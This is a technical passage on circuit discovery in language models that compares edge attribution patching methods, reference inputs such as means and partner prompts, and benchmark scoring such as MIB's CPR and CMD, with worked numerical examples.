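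If the gradient is the same on every prompt, the covariance is zero. Suppose the values are 1, 3 and 5 and the gradient is always 0.4. The scores are then −0.8, 0 and 0.8, which average to 0. If the metric is linear in the value, this is the correct average effect, because mean ablation raises the metric on one prompt and lowers it equally on another. But a search that ranks edges by average score will put this edge last, even though ablating it changes the metric on two of the three prompts.

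Edges whose values depend on which answer is correct usually avoid this, because the gradient of the logit difference also depends on the correct answer. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, and raising its output favours Mary over John. This helps on the Mary prompts and hurts on the John prompts, so the gradient might be +0.4 and −0.4 respectively. With equal numbers of each, the mean output is 0 and every prompt scores +0.4. A mean reference is more likely to hide a component that always pushes towards the right answer, but by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt.

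With paired references, the average score has two parts:

average of (*a* − *a′*) × *g* = (average of *a* − *a′*) × *ḡ* + covariance of (*a* − *a′*) and *g*

Here *a′* is the value on the partner prompt. If a head outputs 6 on every clean prompt and 2 on every partner, and the gradient is always 0.4, the covariance is zero but the first part is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The ABC prompts can have this effect on heads that detect the repeated name, because every partner lacks the repetition.

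The score is nonzero here because clean and partner prompts differ systematically. A counterfactual mean reflects the same difference, so subtracting the mean of 2 in the example also gives 1.6. Pairing doesn't help if the partners come from the same pool as the clean prompts. If a set of agreement prompts uses every singular–plural pair in both directions, the clean and partner prompts have the same average activation. The first part is then zero, and a component with a constant gradient scores zero again.

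### Adding a path from the reference to the clean prompt

EAP can also miss an important edge when the metric is flat at the clean value. Suppose the metric equals the edge's value up to 4 and stays at 4 above that. At a clean value of 5 the slope is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero, even though replacing the 5 with a 1 would lower the metric by 3.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It keeps the subtraction but averages the gradient over *K* points on a straight line between the two prompts:

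EAP-IG(*u* → *v*) = (*a_u(x)* − *a_u(x′)*) · (1/*K*) Σ ∂*m*(*x′* + (*k*/*K*)(*x* − *x′*))/∂(input of *v*)

The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *K*, and *x* and *x′* are the prompts' token vectors. At an intermediate point, the model receives a blend of two vectors, such as those for "keys" and "key", and the blend doesn't correspond to any actual word. With *K* = 1, the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP.

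The reference now has two roles, because it supplies the subtracted value and also determines where the method measures the gradients. The average score over several references therefore no longer has to equal the score for their mean. The table shows this for the flat metric above, with a clean value of 5 and enough points to measure the average slope exactly. (For simplicity, only this one edge moves along the path.)

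| Reference value | EAP score | Average slope along the path | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the three scores | 0 | | 1.67 |
| Mean reference, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The path scores match the true effect of each replacement. This generally holds when only one component changes and everything before it stays at its clean value, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change.

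Roughly speaking, a variant called EAP-IG-activations runs the clean prompt and moves the activations themselves from their reference values to their clean ones. It treats each layer separately because changes in early layers alter later activations, so moving every layer at once would give wrong scores. With *K* points and *L* layers, it needs about *K* × *L* runs, compared with *K* for the version above, which Mueller and colleagues call EAP-IG-inputs.

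Interpolating the inputs takes less compute but mixes more effects together, because every component changes at once as the prompt moves from *x′* to *x*. One edge's gradient therefore depends on how the reference affects the rest of the network, and two references that give an edge the same value can give it different scores. EAP-IG-inputs also needs a reference prompt to start from, and a mean activation doesn't correspond to any prompt. A researcher who subtracts a mean has to start the path from something else, such as a partner prompt or averaged token vectors, and should report which.

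### EAP and EAP-IG compared

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using partner prompts for both the search and the faithfulness test. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On Greater-Than, its small circuits were more faithful by about 0.1, and on naming a capital's country the difference was at least 0.2. EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It had scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low, and the circuit needs that edge.

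EAP-IG had no such advantage on IOI. Circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

It is less clear why EAP-IG works better. Its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects than EAP's did (above 0.8 on every task), but its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked all the edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

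The path between the two prompts may matter less than the name "integrated gradients" suggests. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just two gradients, one at the clean prompt and one at its partner. EAP-IG with five points beat this average only on subject-verb agreement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a gradient at any point other than the clean prompt. If so, the reference's second role is important even when the method ignores the points between the two prompts.

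Later work has moved on from this version of EAP-IG in two ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that EAP-IG weights the gradients wrongly. It gives every point on the path the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and not at all in the next. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over that step:

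EAP-IG: (total change in *a* / *K*) × Σ *gₖ*

CEAP: Σ *gₖ* × (*aₖ₊₁* − *aₖ*)

Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays at 4. The gradient is 1 at the start of the first step and 0 at the start of the second. Equal weighting gives (4 / 2) × (1 + 0) = 2. CEAP gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, which is the full change in the metric. The paper proves that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's score ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, and that the integrated-gradients score can fail to. Transformers also multiply signals together, and the proof doesn't apply there. If other components change the gradient along the way, an activation that ends at its starting value can get a nonzero CEAP score, even though patching it would have no effect.

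In RelP, the modified gradient mentioned earlier, the reference again has the simpler role. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* computes the gradient on the clean prompt while holding the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed, then multiplies it by the clean activation minus the reference activation. Since the gradient depends only on the clean prompt, RelP scores are linear in the reference as long as the metric is fixed, and the covariance result applies to them too. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all of that paper's subject-verb agreement tests, with one backward pass instead of ten. It isn't better everywhere, since its component circuits had low necessity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

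When prompts have no partners, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses zero as the reference in the search. The average RelP score is then the average of *a* × *g*, which equals the covariance of *a* and *g* plus *ā* × *ḡ*. The *ā* × *ḡ* term credits a neuron for a constant contribution. The paper nevertheless tests these circuits with mean ablation, which supplies that constant even when the neuron is left out of the circuit, so the search may include neurons the test doesn't require. The comparison between kinds of circuit gave the same result as with paired prompts, so the mismatch didn't change the paper's main finding.

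### The same problem in images

Integrated gradients began as a way to explain which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, led to a model's output. To score each pixel, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) subtracts a baseline value from the pixel's value and multiplies the result by the average gradient on the path from the baseline image to the real one. The baseline is the reference input. The paper says the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, and suggests a black image for object recognition and all-zero token vectors for text.

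A black baseline can make attribution scores miss the most important feature. Melanoma is often very dark in photographs of skin. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a dark lesion minus a black baseline is close to zero, so the lesion gets almost no importance however strongly the diagnosis depends on it. Circuit searches have the same weakness when an activation is equal on the clean and reference prompts. For example, the position signal in X-Proportion would score zero with any resampled reference.

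One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) calls this expected gradients and argues that it avoids making one particular pixel value unimportant in advance. Black pixels no longer score zero automatically, but if the model is linear, averaging over baselines is equivalent to using their mean, so a pixel at the dataset's average brightness still does. EAP has this limitation for every model with a fixed metric, because it treats the model as linear around the clean prompt. Averaging path scores can avoid it in a nonlinear model. With the flat metric from the table and a clean value of 3, references of 1 and 5 give path scores of 2 and −1, which average 0.5, while the mean reference, 3, gives a score of 0.

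Shapley values, which come from game theory, also require the researcher to choose a value for absent features. To compute them, the researcher starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, which equal 3 and 2. If absent inputs are set to 0, each input gets a score of 3. If they are set to 1, the scores are 3 and 2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in this example, so switching methods wouldn't settle whether the two inputs matter equally.

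Each method divides up the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline, so the scores add up to 6 with the first baseline and 5 with the second. For circuits, the partner prompt therefore determines how much behaviour there is to explain. In Hanna and colleagues' data, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.80 on IOI prompts and 0.03 on their neutral partners, a gap of 3.77. On the capitals task, where the partners had rival answers, the figures were 6.12 and −6.72, a gap of 12.84. More than half of that gap comes from the model's preference for the rival answer on the partner prompt.

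Researchers have not agreed on a standard baseline. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) lists zeros, black or white images and averages over training data among the options in use, and describes the choice as still ambiguous.

### How much the scores vary

The score from a single reference can be far from the average. In the worked example with scores of 1.6, 1.2 and −0.4, the standard deviation is 0.86, slightly more than the average of 0.8. For EAP on one prompt with a fixed metric, the spread of the scores is the size of the gradient times the spread of the reference values.

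Méloux and colleagues measured how much scores vary in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. For each edge, they computed the exact effect of paired patching on every prompt, then compared it with the EAP estimate. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half of their mean, while the standard deviation of EAP scores was often larger than their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent pairs still has a typical error of 10%, which is enough to reorder edges near the cutoff for inclusion.

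Both the clean prompt and its partner change from one pair to the next, so these figures don't show how much a score would change if a researcher kept the clean prompts and redrew only the partners.

The same study also changed the reference while keeping the prompts fixed. The table shows the Jaccard index between each resulting circuit and the one EAP-IG-inputs found using partner prompts, where 1 means the circuits are identical. The reference varies in the first two columns of results, and the method varies instead in the last two.

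| Model and task | Ordinary mean | Mean for each position | EAP | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

In these four cases, switching from partner prompts to a mean changed the circuit less than switching to a different way of estimating the gradient. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the reference mattered more. The partner-prompt and ordinary-mean circuits had an overlap of only 0.57, but because they had 16 and 28 edges, this means the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The larger circuit also contained the smaller in every other pair in the ordinary-mean column, so switching to the ordinary mean either only added edges or only removed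 them.

This is limited reassurance, because a reference could matter more in circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well. The circuits found with partner prompts and ordinary means have at most 28 edges, and those for the Llama models in the table gave a different answer from the full model on roughly two thirds to four fifths of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also created references by adding random noise to the token vectors, and found that the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise. Very weak noise should change each activation roughly in proportion to its strength, so doubling the strength would double every EAP score without changing the ranking. With stronger noise, the changes are no longer proportional, so the ranking can change even though the noise has the same source. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise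 level of about 0.2, in the middle of the range they tested.

Measuring how much EAP scores vary across references would take little compute. With a fixed metric, the gradient on each clean prompt doesn't depend on the reference, so a researcher can compute it once and combine it with the activations from hundreds of reference prompts. Each extra reference needs one forward pass, and its activations can be reused for every clean prompt whose positions match. EAP-IG needs a new path, and usually five more backward passes, for every new pair of clean and reference prompts.

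## Benchmarks and the question of which circuit is correct

When two references lead to different circuits, a faithfulness score can't show which circuit is right, because the score also depends on a reference. Researchers have looked for a more reliable test in models whose algorithm they already know, and in benchmarks that score every search method by one fixed procedure.

### Compiled models

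The Tracr compiler turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested three methods of finding circuits on two of these compiled models, X-Proportion and Reverse, which outputs a sequence in reverse order. Their own method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and ablates each edge in turn. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that ablates as many nodes as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each node. All three methods use resample ablation or approximate it.

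Conmy and colleagues counted an edge as correct if the model needs it under zero ablation. In X-Proportion, this includes the edge that carries only the position signal. Methods based on resampling can't detect that edge, so they recovered the "correct" circuit imperfectly.

Recovery is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Suppose a graph has ten edges, and the model needs four of them under zero ablation but only three of those four under resampling. A perfect resampling search gives those three edges high scores and the other seven a score of zero. If the four zero-ablation edges count as correct, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of correct and incorrect edges. The search ranks 18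 of them correctly and ties the other 6, so it scores 21/24, or 0.875. If the three resampling edges count as correct, it ranks all 3 × 7 = 21 pairs correctly and scores 1.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with the resampling key, and all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. They had also changed two of the methods, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, to score edges instead of nodes. Node scores make it hard to rank edges correctly, since two important nodes can have an unimportant edge between them. ACDC already ablated edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the answer key had caused the problem.

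Perfect recovery is not very impressive here, because the new key lists exactly the edges that matter under resampling, and a working resampling method ought to find those in a network this small. But the experiment shows that a low score against a known circuit can come from a mismatch between two ablations, even when the search has made no mistake.

### How MIB scores a search method

Nobody has an answer key for an ordinary language model. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, therefore scores methods mainly by how well their circuits work when partner prompts, fixed in advance, supply the values for everything outside the circuit. Each method ranks a model's edges. The benchmark then builds circuits from 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and measures the normalised faithfulness *f* of each one. Two areas summarise the results, with *k* for the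 fraction of edges kept:

CPR = ∫ *f(k)* d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f(k)*| d*k*

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit with *f* = 1.5 outperforms the full model, which raises CPR but adds as much to CMD as *f* = 0.5 would. Mueller and colleagues separate the two metrics because earlier work used "faithfulness" for different goals. Some researchers wanted to find the parts of the model that help with a task, while others wanted every part that affects it, including those that hurt performance.

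The benchmark also builds different circuits for the two metrics, using the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. An edge that strongly pushes the model away from the right answer therefore enters a CMD circuit early and a CPR circuit last.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, criticise CPR because large circuits dominate it, and the same applies to CMD. The benchmark joins the measured points with straight lines, which gives the 20% circuit a weight of 0.2 and the 50% circuit a weight of 0.4. The full model always has *f* = 1, so these two circuits carry about four fifths of the weight on sizes where methods can differ. In GPT-2 small they contain roughly 6,500 and 16,000 edges. If one method's circuits were perfect at 1% of edges and below, another's recovered nothing at those sizes, and the two methods matched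 at larger sizes, their CMD scores would differ by only 0.014.

The weights are also why random rankings score about 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD. A random circuit recovers almost nothing until it contains most of the model. If *f* stays at 0 up to 50% of edges and then rises linearly to 1, the area under the curve is 0.25 and the area above it is 0.75.

### Three references for the same search

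Mueller and colleagues varied the reference only for edge attribution patching (EAP), which subtracts the reference value from the clean activation. They ran EAP with means, counterfactual partners and, where feasible, the constants from optimal ablation. Each cell shows CMD, then CPR.

| Model and task | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
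| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colour questions | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.11 / 0.29 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.25 / 0.68 | 0.06 / 1.29 | not run |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.85 | not run |

Counterfactual EAP has a lower CMD than mean EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task on the public test set, and a higher CPR in nine. Mueller and colleagues expected this, saying that the search with partners more closely resembles the test and locates the distinction between the two prompts more precisely.

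Both reasons may have the same cause. MIB's partner for an IOI prompt differs by only one name, so many edges carry the same value in both prompts. Omitting such an edge doesn't worsen the circuit's result, and counterfactual EAP scores the edge zero. Mean EAP may give it a high score, because the edge can still carry information about the names that a mean would remove. The edge then takes up a place in the circuit without improving the result. If the test used means, omitting the edge might worsen the result.

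Approximation error could also contribute, since EAP's estimates should be more accurate for a close partner than for a mean. The benchmark has no results for exact patching with means or for EAP-IG with means, so we can't tell whether the mean is a poor reference, EAP estimates its effect poorly, or both.

### Where the mean reference wins

On IOI, mean EAP has a higher CPR than counterfactual EAP in both Qwen (0.71 against 0.26) and Llama (0.98 against 0.85). In Qwen, counterfactual EAP's CPR is slightly below that of a random ranking (0.28), but its CMD of 0.15 is a little better than mean EAP's.

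These two results can't come from the same circuits. For any value of *f*, *f* + |1 − *f*| is at least 1, so CPR and CMD for a single set of circuits must add up to at least 1. For counterfactual EAP on Qwen, they add up to 0.41. The search evidently gave useful edges scores of large magnitude, since the circuits chosen by magnitude work well, but some of those scores must have been negative. An edge with a large negative score is among the first added to a CMD circuit and among the last added to a CPR circuit. EAP may have given an important edge the wrong sign, or the edge may oppose the right answer on its own even though the rest of the circuit doesn't work without it.

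The same arithmetic applies to mean EAP on GPT-2 small, where CPR and CMD are both 0.29. The CPR is close to random, but ranking by size produces circuits that are much better than random. Optimal EAP has almost the same CMD but a CPR of 0.95, so the mean and optimal constants aren't interchangeable on this task, even though Mueller and colleagues describe their scores as similar overall.

A better gradient estimate removes counterfactual EAP's problem on Qwen. With the same partners, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.63 and a CMD of 0.02, so the mean's lead seems to reflect a weakness of EAP more than of counterfactual references. Most of the lead also disappears on MIB's private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that aren't in the public data. The scores on that set are 0.34 for the mean and 0.27 for the partners. The gap for Llama also narrows, to 0.94 against 0.87.

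CPR rewards high performance, so it can't show on its own that mean ablation finds a more accurate circuit. In Llama, the mean's CMD of 0.04 is worse than the partners' 0.01, even though its CPR of 0.98 looks like nearly perfect agreement with the full model.

### A model with a known circuit

MIB includes one model whose correct circuit is known. Following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer to implement a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because its weights were learned by gradient descent, it should be somewhat more realistic than a compiled model. Once a search method has ranked the edges, its ranking is scored by AUROC against the known circuit, which requires no further ablation.

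| Search method | Reference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | Counterfactual | 0.81 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.78 |
| EAP | Optimal | 0.77 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Counterfactual | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | None | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | Counterfactual | 0.28 |

Here the mean beats the partners, which supports the view that counterfactual EAP's lead elsewhere depends on the counterfactual test. A plausible reason for the mean's advantage is that the model has to read the correct name from the prompt to output it, and MIB's partner leaves that name where it was. An edge that carries the name can therefore get less credit with a partner than with a mean, much as the position edge in X-Proportion gets none with resampling.

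A gap of 0.05 in one small model is weak evidence. The random score, an average over three rankings, fell 0.06 short of its expected value of 0.5. The best method in the table also uses counterfactual partners. In a trained model, as in a compiled one, whether the model needs an edge listed in the answer key can depend on the ablation.

The results for exact patching are harder to explain. Exact patching measures the effect that EAP only estimates, and on GPT-2 IOI it has the best CMD (0.02) and the best CPR (2.30) of any method Mueller and colleagues tested. But on Qwen IOI its CMD is 0.49, much worse than counterfactual EAP's 0.15. They suggest that it may have done worse because they ran it on fewer examples, as each run takes so long. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated at once.

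Noise from a small sample should pull AUROC towards 0.5, so it doesn't easily explain a score of 0.28. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, almost the same as counterfactual EAP. Exact patching may therefore have separated the circuit's edges from the others but ranked them below the others instead of above, perhaps because ablating them raised the metric. This is a guess from a single number. Redundant edges in the known circuit could also push the score below chance when edges are measured separately, since removing one of them would have little effect, but EAP also scores edges separately and did much better.

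### Crossing the references

A cross-test would show how much of the counterfactual advantage comes from matching the search to the test. Researchers would search for a circuit once with each reference, then test every circuit with every reference. In the table below, the column for partner tests holds MIB's measured CMD scores for GPT-2 IOI, and the two columns for mean tests hold invented scores for two possible outcomes.

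| Search reference | Tested with partners | Tested with means, if matching explains the gap | Tested with means, if partners find better circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Means | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If each search finds the circuit that scores higher on the test using the same kind of reference inputs, the benchmark's ranking mostly reflects its choice of test. If circuits found with partners score higher on both tests, partners are the better choice for finding circuits, at least on that task. Scores should be compared only within a column, because the test reference also sets the zero point of faithfulness.

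The search method, the circuit sizes, the metric and the rule for selecting edges would have to stay fixed. Running the grid with exact patching on a small model, as well as with EAP, would help rule out approximation error. If the results were mixed, researchers could compare how well the circuits predict the full model's errors.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, have done half of this. They took existing kinds of circuit for IOI and the docstring task and tested each with means, paired resampling and optimal constants. The table gives the normalised scores. (Edge Pruning learns a mask over edges.)

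| Task and circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, manual | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
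| Docstring, ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The circuit with faithfulness closest to 1 depends on the ablation. On IOI, it is the EAP-IG circuit when ablating with means or optimal constants and the Edge Pruning circuit when resampling. On the docstring task, it is a different circuit for each of the three ablations, so a researcher could defend any of the three circuits as the most faithful by choosing the ablation that favors it.

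The circuits differ enormously in size, so the table doesn't rank the search methods fairly. It also doesn't vary the search reference, as a full cross-test would. Zhang and colleagues chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits as the smallest they had evaluated that reached 0.85 with resampling on validation prompts. Yet only the Edge Pruning circuit scores closest to 1 under resampling, while the two EAP-IG circuits score closer to 1 under another ablation. Testing a circuit with the same ablation used to select it therefore doesn't guarantee the score closest to 1.

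Their main concern is whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. With mean ablation, the manual IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. With resampling, agreement falls to 91.2% on the prompts the model gets right and rises to 40.6% on those it gets wrong. The other three IOI circuits also reproduce more of the model's errors under resampling than under mean ablation. Part of the rise may come from the circuits making more mistakes overall, since IOI offers only two names to choose from. Indiscriminate mistakes can't explain the whole rise, though, because under resampling the manual circuit picks the wrong name on only 8.8% of the prompts that the model gets right.

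Zhang and colleagues then used mean ablation to search for attention heads at particular token positions that would restore the missing errors. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors. Adding 63 of these heads to the manual circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. So the original circuit omits parts of the model that help determine the model's wrong answers, which an average faithfulness of 0.956 did not reveal. The longer circuit better describes what GPT-2 does on IOI prompts, including when it fails, though the shorter one may still be the better description of how it finds the right name.

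### Methods without reference inputs

Information flow routes, a method that Mueller and colleagues adapted for MIB, needs neither a partner nor a mean. It gives an edge a high score if the sender's output accounts for much of the receiver's input. For a sender with output *a_u* and a receiver with total input *a_v*, the score is proportional to

max(‖*a_v*‖ − ‖*a_v* − *a_u*‖, 0)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the receiver's input is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1) from three senders. Subtracting the senders one at a time leaves vectors with sizes 2, 3 and 7, compared with 6 for the full input. The unscaled scores are therefore 4, 3 and 0. After scaling to add up to 1, they are about 0.57, 0.43 and 0.

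This method uses no reference inputs, but it still measures each contribution against a baseline of zero, because *a_v* − *a_u* is what the receiver would get if the sender's output were zero. A sender that adds the same large vector on every prompt can therefore score highly, even if that vector has nothing to do with the task. The formula also contains no metric, so the scores don't depend on which answers the researcher wants to compare.

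The method's circuits did poorly in most of MIB's tests. On IOI, its CMD was 0.75 for Gemma and 0.83 for Llama, worse than random rankings at 0.69 and 0.74, although it beat random rankings in eight of the 11 combinations. The counterfactual test probably puts it at a disadvantage, because a circuit gains nothing from an edge whose value is the same in both prompts. On the model with a known circuit, it scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs, so that score doesn't distinguish it from the method with the best average results on MIB's other tests.

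Attribution from zero, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used for prompts without partners, also needs no reference inputs. In that paper, RelP did better than integrated gradients, and circuits built from neurons inside the MLP blocks were the sparsest, whether the circuits were tested with means or zeros. This is again only part of a cross-test, since the search used zero each time.

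### Later results on MIB

Later work on the benchmark has mostly tried new search methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* added RelP to the Llama results. RelP and counterfactual EAP both have an average CMD of 0.08 over five tasks, while mean EAP averages 0.15. The test still used counterfactual activations, so the gap between the two versions of EAP is ambiguous for the same reason as before.

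*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* explains that the 2025 competition based on MIB also kept the fixed partners. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined three EAP-based methods with edge pruning and topped the leaderboard on both metrics.

Arora and colleagues have since taken first place on CPR with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, learns one ranking of a model's components that works at many circuit sizes. Each training step picks a random size, gives partner activations to the components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference.

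An average of 5.6 is far from the 1 that a copy of the full model would score. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide low faithfulness at others. They propose another score, compactness, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Integrated gradients has slightly better compactness than their method for some kinds of component, but a version of their method that trains more often on small circuits does better than both.

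Matryoshka attribution uses partner activations in both training and testing, so its circuits may depend on them more than circuits found from a single gradient estimate do. Testing the top-ranked MIB circuits with mean ablation would show whether they fail as two of Senthil Kumar's docstring circuits did.
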